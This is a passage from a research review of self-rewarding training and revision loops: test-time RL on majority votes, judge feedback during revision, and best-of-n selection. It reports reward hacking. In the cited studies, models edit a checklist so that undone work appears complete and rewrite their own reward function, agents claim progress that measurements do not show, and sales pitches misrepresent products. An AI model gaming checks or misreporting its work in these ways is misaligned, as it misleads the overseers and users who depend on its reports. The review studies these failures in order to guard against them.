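Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers gave only slightly higher accuracy than training it on majority votes. After training on votes, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average accuracy on AMC more than 20 points above the score of the untrained model's majority vote. Sharpening each question separately couldn't have done this, because a fully sharpened model is right only where its original majority was right. Training must have changed the majority answer on many questions, probably because the questions share weights. Ding's work shows that sharing weights can spread an error, but it can evidently spread improvements too, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B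 trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

Some of those habits had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which is odd if the model's only weakness is mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. The model had probably learned to finish its answers in a form that the grading program could read, which is useful but makes its reasoning seem to have improved more than it did.

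Gains over an untrained model also depend on how well the untrained model scores. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reran TTRL on seven models. Its trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.3% on AMC, close to the 32.3% that Zuo and colleagues reported. But its untrained version scored only 4.5%, compared with 23.3% in Zuo and colleagues' paper, so the same procedure appears to have added 27 points in one paper and 9 in the other. Differences between training methods within one paper are therefore more informative than gains over its untrained models.

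### What happens when training continues

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on far more questions, about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded answers that matched the model's majority answer, and compared the results with training on the true answers. At first, the self-trained model did as well on AIME and AMC problems as the model trained on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell, while its reward for matching the majority kept rising.

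The share of correct rewards fell too. The "Lucky Hit" effect depends on wrong answers being scattered, and sharpening makes them converge. Once every rollout gives the same wrong answer, every rollout wrongly earns a reward of 1.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by varying the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty on drift and the number of rollouts. Some of these choices mattered a good deal, but nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a basic limit of such rewards and that tuning can only delay it. They credit Shafayat and colleagues (2025) with an earlier analysis of reward hacking in training on majority votes.

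They also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence, which failed in different ways:

| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions that are far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the answer as a whole | Very short answers |
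| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |

The last three failures can be explained by how each reward is calculated. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens together have a probability of 0.35, but a hundred have less than 0.0001, so the model gets a higher reward for shorter answers. The two entropy rewards are averages over tokens. A model that repeats a phrase can predict each further repetition almost perfectly, so padding an answer with repetition improves the average. Majority voting uses only the final answers and doesn't directly reward brevity or repetition, which may be why it failed more slowly.

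The starting model also matters, because a model that is usually right when it is confident can learn from its own votes for longer. In another comparison by He and colleagues, nearly all the rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B were wrong by step 200. A model of the same size that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. The base Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version with further training failed later. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers.

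### Why small sets of questions seem safe

He and colleagues then varied the number of questions from 32 to 16,384 while keeping every run at 600 steps of 32 questions each. Runs with 32 or 128 questions remained stable, while runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three random seeds, the 32-question run never collapsed and the 512-question run always did.

More practice on each question can't explain the collapse, because the smallest run visited each question 600 times and the 512-question run fewer than 40 times. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the 32-question run had drifted by 0.057 nats and the 512-question run by about twice as much. The results would also fit Ding's account of shared weights, in which small sets settle before a common error can grow. A simpler mechanism would fit too. This kind of training learns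 from differences in reward between rollouts of the same question, so it learns nothing when every rollout earns the same reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. The 32-question run soon reached almost complete agreement, which would have left it little to learn from.

In a more realistic test, He and colleagues trained a model on 40 AMC problems, as an operator might adapt one to a small batch of work. Accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and AIME 2024. They conclude that test-time training on small, specialized problem sets is a safe use of these rewards.

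One experiment used 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong and held more than 40% of 64 votes, and trained the model on those votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels were right and the model had become more confident in its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved. The training was "safe" in the sense that it did not damage the model's general ability. But it did nothing for the 32 questions, and would have failed completely if those were the questions users wanted answered.

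Training on single questions produced the same pattern. He and colleagues trained separately on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. It corrected two wrong answers and lost one correct one. They also trained on six problems where the highest-rewarded attempts were mostly wrong, and the model began to solve two other problems, the same two it had corrected when trained on them directly. Training on one problem can therefore help with another, but this experiment doesn't establish how often.

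### Questions that got worse

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions through TTRL. They compared each question's share of correct rollouts at the first three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with its share at the last five. A question counted as "degraded" if its share started at 50% or more and fell by more than 20 percentage points, and as "learned" if its share started below 15% and ended at 50% or more.

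Across two benchmarks, three models got worse on 21.6% of questions and newly learned only 0.7%. Lin and colleagues argue that average accuracy hid this damage, because most of the visible gain came from the models more consistently solving questions they could already solve.

The harm differed enormously between models. On MATH-500, the results were:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Test accuracy before and after |
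|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

The Llama model accounts for 269 of the roughly 343 degraded questions behind the 21.6% figure. Qwen3-4B was hardly harmed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the votes mostly reinforcing correct answers, since the model already answered 74.4% of the questions reliably. They report that on the Llama model's questions that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer at first won about 58% of the votes, but it lost ground early and won almost none by the last third of training.

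The 31-to-1 ratio of degraded to learned questions overstates the imbalance, because the two categories have very different thresholds. Lin and colleagues class a question that rises from 30% to 90% correct as "marginal stable", but one that falls from 90% to 30% as degraded. They also measure the starting point from checkpoints saved during training, so they count any very early improvement as something the model could already do.

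A more serious problem is that the reported figures are inconsistent. On the Llama model's degraded questions, accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points. These questions made up 53.8% of the set, so their losses should have lowered overall accuracy by 34 points. Lin and colleagues report almost no offsetting gains, yet they also report that test accuracy rose by 8 points. The late starting point can't plausibly explain the gap, because accuracy would have had to rise to nearly 90% early in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the changes for individual questions imply a fall of about 9 points, but the reported accuracy rose by 4.

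The exact amount of damage is therefore uncertain, but there is much better evidence that the model gets worse at some questions. Wang and colleagues, who showed that more votes entrench a wrong majority, found the same kind of losses when they followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct through training on AMC. However, their model eventually recovered most of the questions that its initial majority had answered correctly, and it solved a few new ones.

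### How far the two studies disagree

The size of the question sets explains part of the disagreement between He and colleagues and Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues report their worst losses on MATH-500, which has 500 questions, close to the 512 at which He and colleagues saw reward hacking. Losses were less severe on the smaller sets. On the 83 AMC problems, the Llama model degraded on 10, stayed reliable on 20 and learned 1. On the 30 AIME problems, it degraded on 1, stayed reliable on 4 and learned 1.

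The AMC result still shows that a small set doesn't prevent losses on individual questions. The Llama model lost about a third of the problems it could initially solve, even though its average accuracy rose from 20.6% to 31.3%. He and colleagues would call this run a success because they look for a collapse in overall accuracy, while Lin and colleagues count the ten lost questions. Both views can be right. The 32 wrong answers that He and colleagues deliberately reinforced are an extreme case of the harm that Lin and colleagues describe.

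Wang and colleagues present more direct evidence against the claim that small sets are safe. They trained five models with a fixed budget and reported the final accuracy, because an operator without answers can't tell when to stop. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, TTRL collapsed with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These models solved fewer than 1% of the problems before training, so they had almost no correct answers to reinforce. A small set limits how far errors spread from one question to another, but the model also needs to be right reasonably often at the start, which an operator without answers can't check.

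### Larger models and other subjects

Zuo and colleagues see a trend toward better results with larger models. But after training, Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in these experiments, scored only 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the four benchmarks. Leading commercial models are far more capable, and their higher starting accuracy should help. But operators would presumably use them on harder questions, and the results would depend on how often the majority answer to those questions is right.

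Gains outside mathematics were mostly smaller. On GPQA, scores changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points for Zuo and colleagues' six main models, and by −0.8 to +2.6 points for the five models that Wang and colleagues trained with TTRL. Mehrish and Vascon report much larger gains for some models, but the starting scores again explain much of this. Their untrained Mistral-Nemo scored 3.3% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. After TTRL it scored 24.6%, so it had apparently learned to give a readable answer without learning any science.

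*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) reports results for TTRL on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 25.8% to 35.6% and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 36.8% to 46.9%. So TTRL can help with general knowledge questions, at least for small models that start from a low score.

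Wang and colleagues used only the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has 1,351 questions, and their results were much more mixed. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.4% to 76.1%, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 53.6% to 46.0%, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%, and the Llama model collapsed. The small number of questions and their multiple-choice format may both have contributed. Wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are limited to a few options, whereas wrong answers to an open mathematics problem can take any number of values, so a wrong pseudo-label on a multiple-choice question will match and reward more of the wrong rollouts.

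None of these tests involved an agent that takes actions over many steps. Zuo and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

### Repairs to the vote

The main proposals for improving TTRL keep the model as its own judge. They either use more information from the rollouts than just which answer won, or make smaller updates when that answer is in doubt.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SCOPE, which weights each rollout's vote by the model's confidence. It splits the rollout into steps, averages the confidence within each step, and uses the mean over all steps as the weight. Two confident rollouts can then outvote three hesitant ones. SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and gives each its own pseudo-label, so that training can reinforce more than one plausible answer. On four models, it scored an average of 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than TTRL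 and used about 10% more computation. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, it scored 1.3 points lower.

Even so, most of the pseudo-labels were still wrong in a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the share of correct labels rose from 25.4% to 30.7%. When Lin and colleagues ran SCOPE on the three models in their own study, it improved on TTRL by an average of 5.5 points for the Llama model and 1.9 for Qwen3-4B, but scored 0.3 lower for Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the Llama model's gain entirely to questions that the model could already solve. A higher average with SCOPE therefore doesn't mean that a model got worse on fewer questions.

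CoRE, the method of Mehrish and Vascon, also looks at whether rollouts support one another. It links rollouts that reach the same answer, and it makes the link stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and the model was confident in both. Every rollout starts with equal weight. The procedure then repeatedly shifts weight toward rollouts with strong links to others that already have weight, until the weights settle, and the answer with the most weight becomes the pseudo-label. Without confidence, a correct group of n rollouts beats a larger wrong group of m only if

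average link in the correct group > (m − 1)/(n − 1) · average link in the wrong group

For 8 correct rollouts to prevail over 24 wrong ones, the links within the correct group must be about 3.3 times as strong as those within the wrong group. Wording alone is unlikely to produce this, since similarity of wording rarely differs that much. But with the gap in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured between correct and incorrect rollouts, the correct group can prevail even if its links are slightly weaker. If the model is more confident in its wrong answers, the correct group's links must be more than 3.3 times as strong.

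Over 42 combinations of models and question sets, CoRE gained an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. In the three combinations where Mehrish and Vascon compared speed, CoRE reached the final accuracy of majority voting in 54% to 70% fewer steps. But a third of the 42 combinations use only the harder problems of MATH-500, where CoRE did best. Without them, its average advantage over majority voting is about 0.6 points. On the full MATH-500 set, CoRE scored below majority voting for six of the seven models, by up to 2.3 points.

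DARE, a method from Du and colleagues, gives every answer a reward based on its share of the rollouts and the model's uncertainty, instead of relying on a single pseudo-label. It adds a bonus for rare but confident answers and discards the least likely answers. It beat TTRL by an average of 2.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.0 points on Qwen3-1.7B, including gains on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Like CoRE, it depends on the model being confident in correct minority answers.

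PC-Dr.DPO (Wang et al., 2026) is more cautious. It trains on pairs of rollouts, one that gives the chosen answer and one that doesn't. When the rollouts disagree, the method concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks the same way, which makes the update smaller. It also stores the rollouts for a question as soon as they all agree. If a later vote favors a different answer, it trains on the stored rollouts instead of the new pseudo-label.

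PC-Dr.DPO helped most where plain TTRL did worst. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended at 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO, compared with 10.9% under TTRL, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended at 64.7%, compared with 46.0%. The Llama model, which had collapsed under TTRL, finished slightly above its starting accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 settings. It was strictly better in 18 of those 24 and tied in four, and in the other two every method collapsed, including PC-Dr.DPO.

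The same caution can also preserve a wrong majority answer. If all the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, the method stores it and makes it harder for later votes to replace it with the right one. The other repairs have a related weakness. Confidence adds information that vote counts lack, but it comes from the same model, and a systematic misunderstanding can make that model's answers both unanimous and confident.

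He and colleagues therefore looked for a better source of rewards than agreement. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and asked the model to check its own solutions. Checking a solution takes little arithmetic, even when finding one is hard. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 4,000 puzzles, and both reached higher accuracy than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dropped as the models found solutions that their own checks wrongly accepted. The share then recovered to above 50%, and true accuracy rose throughout.

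The quality of the checking still mattered. The base 1.7B model improved with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown is an unusually favorable case, because a small model can check a solution in a few lines. Checking a legal brief or a research summary may be nearly as hard as writing one.

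## Experiments on agents that revise their work from a judge's feedback

An agent that repeatedly revises a draft can exploit the judge's errors even though the model's weights don't change. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* and used human readers to check the judge.

### Essays that pleased the judge more than the readers

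Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a language model acted as the judge, which scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. Another copy acted as the author and rewrote the essay. Each essay went through five rounds. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

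Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities also rated the essays by the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions. Finally, an "offline" judge scored the essays. It was identical to the judge in the loop, except that it saw one essay at a time without the earlier rounds, and its scores never reached the author.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop rated the original essays about as people did, but it rated the revised ones much higher than people did. Its scores stayed high in the last round, when the human ratings fell. The offline judge stayed close to the human raters, so the inflation can't come simply from using a language model as a judge. Hiding the earlier rounds from the judge still might not solve the problem for an operator, because the author never revised its essays to raise the offline judge's scores.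 If it had, its revisions might have exploited that judge's errors too.

Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds they included in the author's and the judge's contexts. With one round each, the judge's scores rose clearly above the human ratings, and with three each, the gap was larger. But when one had three rounds and the other had one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Long context therefore can't be the main cause of the gap, because the unequal pairs had more text in context than the pair with one round each.

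Their explanation is that the two copies make the same mistakes when given the same dialogue. The author makes a change and wrongly rates it as an improvement, and the judge makes the same error because it is the same model with the same text in its context. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. With only 23 essays in each combination, the test may also have missed a smaller gap in the unequal pairs.

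The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its judge still overrated the revised essays, but the human ratings were rising in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Each model was also both writer and judge, so GPT-4 may have been harder to fool as a judge, or it may have been a better writer. The experiment ended after five rounds, so we don't know what further revision would have done.

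For GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters agreed well on only one part of the rubric, conventions, where both scores kept rising. On depth, details and style, the human ratings leveled off after one round or fell toward the end. Chen and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original.

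### What newer models gain from revision

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including the leading ones of 2025, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged which ones each answer met. Over five turns, the models gained almost nothing from revising without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 31% and improved by 1.8 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. But when the models were told which criteria they had failed, most of the large ones scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

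These models could evidently make corrections but had trouble finding what to correct. But the near-perfect scores exaggerate the benefit of feedback, because the feedback listed the same criteria that determined the score. A model could raise its score by adding a sentence for each missing item, without improving the answer as a whole.

Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, studied revision in professional work. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patents for nine inventions and revised them over four rounds. A separate judge scored the drafts from 1 to 10 on five aspects, including the strength of the patent claims and the quality of the figures. In half of the conditions the drafting model received the judge's report, and in the others it received only a request to improve the draft. The judge gave these average scores:

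| Reasoning setting | First draft | After revision without the report | After revision with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

At the Instant setting, the model achieved 0.90 of the 1.28-point gain without seeing the report. The remaining 0.38 points could reflect better patents, or drafts that fit the judge's preferences more closely.

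A patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts and rated them 1.85 points lower on average than the judge did. A constant difference would not change how the drafts rank, but agreement varied greatly by aspect, with a correlation of 0.83 for figure quality and only 0.10 for claim strength. Following the judge's advice on figures probably moved the drafts toward what the attorney wanted, but there is little reason to expect the same of its advice on claims. Koike-Akino and colleagues therefore warn against treating a higher judge score as evidence of a better patent.

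Noise in the scores can also be mistaken for progress. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), the open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed and edited each of 984 research papers for ten rounds. In the most successful version, which allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. When the same model repeatedly reviewed the unedited papers, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%. The edits made higher scores more likely, but an increase in any one paper's score could easily have been due to chance. Allowing the model to invent results gave no further advantage. No human reviewers rated the edited papers, so it isn't clear whether the edits improved them or only made them more appealing to the model.

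In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers raised their average scores after revision by 0.30 for AI-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones, but the revisions may not explain the whole increase. The AI reviewers had previously rejected these papers, and some had probably received unusually low scores by chance. Their average would therefore be likely to rise on a second review even without edits.

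### What the judge needs to see

The essay experiment might suggest that a judge should see as little as possible. But Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a judge can do serious damage if it can't see what the work is supposed to achieve. They used IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements on such things as length, format and keywords, which a program can check. The original answers met 84% of 1,664 requirements. The model then revised each answer once, with different kinds of feedback:

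| Feedback | Change in the share of requirements met |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +2.5 points |
| From a judge that saw only the answer | −14.5 points |
| From a judge that also saw the instruction | +3.8 points |
| The program's exact list of failures | +5.9 points |

The model could always reread the instruction while it revised. With no feedback, it fixed 98 failures and broke 56 requirements that it had met. With feedback from the judge that saw only the answer, it fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of these requirements, and the model broke the other 146 as a side effect of edits elsewhere in the answer.

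On a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met kept falling with further rounds, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. With the judge that saw the instruction, the share rose to about 93% over three rounds and leveled off. Without feedback, it reached 90%, so the better-informed judge added only a few points.

Some operators show a judge the user's request but not the rules they have set elsewhere. This mistake is more common than hiding the entire task, which few operators would do. Kumar and colleagues simulated it by removing the checkable requirements from the request that the judge saw. One round of revision then lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, and two repetitions gave nearly the same result. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 also did harm when that judge saw only the answer, so the problem wasn't limited to the original judge, a Gemini model.

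Whether a well-informed judge helped depended on the model and the task. On school arithmetic problems, feedback from the Gemini judge led the model to correct 23 wrong solutions but spoil 29 correct ones, even though the judge had seen the problems. Haiku 4.5's feedback raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Asking the model to revise without feedback was worse than either, and led it to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a word limit by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to check a finished calculation against, so the request mainly prompts it to change a correct answer.

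They conclude that the accuracy of a judge's complaints matters more than how many errors it finds. This fits the 331 broken requirements well. The general claim is less certain, because they reached it after an earlier prediction failed, and their follow-up tests compared only three kinds of feedback. Acting on only the most serious complaint reduced the damage from the uninformed judge by about 60% but didn't make that judge safe to use.

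Together with the essay experiment, these results suggest that a judge should see the complete task and any source material, but not necessarily its past exchanges with the author. Nowicki and Bhat describe a grader that works much like this.

### Side effects and loopholes

A loop can also do harm when its judge is accurate. In another 2024 study, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise social media posts to increase engagement from a simulated audience. The posts also became more toxic. The judge may have correctly scored toxic posts as more engaging, in which case a more accurate measure of engagement wouldn't have helped. The operator would have needed to measure toxicity separately or include it in the score.

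Pan and colleagues distinguish such a side effect from reward hacking, where the judge and human raters disagree about how well the output meets the same goal. The distinction helps with diagnosis but matters less to someone who reads the posts. If the operator wanted posts that were both engaging and civil, engagement was an incomplete proxy for quality.

El and Zou (2025) found related effects in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained small models to win over simulated audiences. In sales pitches, training made Qwen3-8B misrepresent products 40% or 57% more often, depending on the method. However, the rate started at about 1%, and the 57% increase fell to 9% when the audience was simulated from demographic profiles instead of full biographies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 6% and 14%, less than the typical variation of about 20% between runs of the untrained model. These sales results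 are therefore weak evidence that training for approval reliably makes models less honest.

Repeated feedback can also lead a model to a loophole that it would almost never find in one attempt. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models tasks in which only cheating earned a high score. In one task, the model had to edit a checklist file so that research work it hadn't done appeared complete. After seeing each low score, the model reflected on how to do better and tried again with its earlier attempts in view, without any change to its weights.

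GPT-4o-mini never found this strategy in 10,000 separate attempts but found it in 2% of the sequences with reflection. Extra attempts alone can't account for this. Even if the true rate for a single attempt were 3 in 10,000, about the highest rate consistent with 10,000 failures, ten independent attempts would succeed only 0.3% of the time. More capable models found the strategy more often and after fewer reflections, and the highest rate among the four models was 97%.

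That figure is weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the model could not earn a high score honestly and the prompts pressed it to improve. It does show that single attempts are a poor test of an agent that will keep trying. A developer who had run 10,000 single-attempt tests of GPT-4o-mini would have seen no sign of the problem.

McKee-Reid and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a more extreme task, and neither model rewrote its own reward function through reflection alone. But when the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on the successful attempts that reflection had produced in easier tasks, it did rewrite the function in two of three runs, though rarely. It never did so after training on successful single attempts. Reflection may therefore produce the rare exploits that later training makes more common, although three runs are few for such a rare behavior.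 Wahi has observed similar gaming in production loops that revise prompts.

*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) proposes using this ability to repair a flawed rubric. The model first games the rubric, then uses its answer to identify the flaw and rewrite the rubric. This can work only if the model recognizes that its answer defeats the purpose of the task. If it shares the misunderstanding built into the rubric, as the author and judge may have done in the essay experiment, it has no basis for changing the rubric.

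### Claimed progress and measured progress

Kumar and colleagues could have corrected their uninformed judge by giving it a text with the relevant facts, but sometimes nobody has written those facts down. For example, a judge can read an entire website and still not know whether a change will attract more customers. Park and Choi (2026) studied this problem in a small controlled experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*. The experiment was prompted by a six-week deployment in which an agent kept reporting progress while outside measures stayed flat.

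In one experiment, an agent repeatedly edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. The visitors were simulated, and their response depended on four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of the text. The agent didn't know this formula and had no access to the computer that counted the sign-ups. In each cycle, the agent made a change, and an evaluator either accepted the new version or restored the last accepted one.

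Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- **The agent's own report.** This evaluator accepted any change that the agent called an improvement.
- **A strong judge.** A more capable model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default.
- **Measured sign-ups.** This evaluator accepted a change only if the number of sign-ups rose.

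Each evaluator controlled three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The sites started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes without a gain | Average peak in sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
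| Strong judge | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run that relied on the agent's own report, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a customer testimonial and other conventional marketing features. It described each addition as an improvement, but sign-ups fell to 91.

The strong judge rejected six of the ten changes that brought no gain, but it also rejected three of the eight that worked. One of the changes it wrongly approved added a new header and a list of benefits, which seemed to make the page clearer, but sign-ups fell by 23. Making the judge more skeptical wouldn't have solved this, since it was already rejecting too many good changes. It could work out the size of the page and the length of the text, but it couldn't predict how strongly visitors would react to them.

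Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success could be checked in the files. The site had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, have exactly three steps, and use between 40 and 80 words. On this task, the same strong judge accepted only changes that brought a gain, so the gap between it and direct measurement disappeared. Half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report still brought no gain, because that evaluator didn't check the files.

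This contrast is good evidence that the judge's main problem was missing information. It doesn't prove that a judge that only reads the work must fail at open-ended goals, because a judge given the visitors' formula could have predicted the results. But real operators rarely have such a formula. Park and Choi cite reports from large online experiments in which about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible brought no improvement or made things worse.

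In three additional runs, the agent learned whether its changes were accepted or rejected after measurement, but not the number of sign-ups. The final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 in the runs where it saw the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from undoing bad changes rather than from more informative feedback.

The experiment was a pilot with three runs per evaluator, one agent model and one open-ended task, so the size of the effect could easily change with other tasks and models. Its simulated visitors responded immediately and without random variation, whereas real sales figures are noisy and often arrive late. The measured evaluator had a perfect record by definition, since it accepted only measured gains. The original plan counted an accepted change as a failure only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same. No evaluator had any failures under that definition,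 because every bad change they accepted reduced sign-ups. Park and Choi disclose that they broadened the definition to include losses, which is clearly more sensible.

Direct measurement also misses anything the measured quantity doesn't capture. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose by 7. The strong judge had rejected this change because it would bring in unverified accounts, a reasonable objection that the sign-up count couldn't reflect.

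### Learning from a game's own score

Revision can bring large gains when the feedback is reliable. In *EvoTest*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents play text adventure games such as *Detective* and *Zork*, in which the player types commands and the game awards points for progress. An agent played the same game several times from the same starting position, normally with a limit of 110 moves. After each game, a second agent read the full transcript and proposed changes to the first agent's instructions, memory, settings and use of tools. The underlying model's weights stayed fixed.

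The feedback was the game's own score and the transcript. The score showed whether the player had done well, and the transcript helped explain why. For instance, if a player kept trying to go west where there was no exit, the second agent could add a rule against repeating failed moves. It also recorded the actions that had earned points.

EvoTest doesn't assume that these changes are improvements. Before each new game, it compares the previous configuration with the proposed ones and chooses the one with the highest value of

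average score + β · √(ln N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of games played so far, n is the number played with that configuration, and β controls how strongly the system favors configurations it has rarely tried. If a new configuration scores badly, its average falls and the system can return to the old one. The second agent may misread a transcript, but the mistake then shows up in the game score. The evaluator that measured sign-ups provided a similar check, but EvoTest has to play a whole game with a bad configuration before rejecting it.

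EvoTest performed 38% better than the strongest method that evolved only the prompt, and 57% better than reinforcement learning that updated the weights between games. It was also the only method to win any games, winning two, *Detective* and *Library*. He, Liu and colleagues show that an agent can learn quickly from its own attempts without changing its weights. But the agent always replayed the same game, so some of the gain probably came from remembering the right moves, which wouldn't help in a game it had never seen.

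## Experiments on picking the best-scored of many answers

Best-of-n can have a judge score thousands of answers to the same question, far more than the handful of drafts it scores in a revision loop. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect of optimizing against a judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its preferences to act as judges. As optimization against these judges continued, the original model's scores rose and then fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

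Several later experiments used questions with known answers instead of the stand-in. They show that the fall depends heavily on the judge, and that a good judge can still produce large gains at thousands of samples. They also test ways to keep those gains when the judge is poor.

### Finding where to stop

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built the judge's error themselves. A small language model wrote 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt, and a reward model scored them. They set true quality equal to the score for most answers, but made it fall as the score rose among the highest-scoring ones. Even if this error affects only the top 5% of answers, the highest-scoring of 50 samples comes from that group 92% of the time. Average true quality rose at first and then fell, as in the work of Gao and colleagues.

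A second experiment used judges whose errors arose naturally. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with only 44 million weights on the preferences of an established reward model. In some runs, they corrupted 25% of the labels. Each judge scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some runs again showed a rise and a fall.

Their HedgeTune procedure looks for the peak of such a curve:

1. The operator collects a sample of answers and obtains two scores for each, one from the judge and one that measures true quality.
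2. HedgeTune converts the judge's scores into percentiles, u, between 0 and 1.
3. For a given n, it calculates how fast average true quality changes as n grows. Writing q(u) for the true quality at percentile u, this rate is ∫ q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du.
4. It searches for the n at which the rate is zero and rounds it to a whole number.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only for percentiles u above e^(−1/n), which is 0.951 for n = 20. Drawing more than 20 samples therefore shifts probability from answers below about the 95th percentile to answers above it. This is worthwhile only if the higher-scoring answers really are better.

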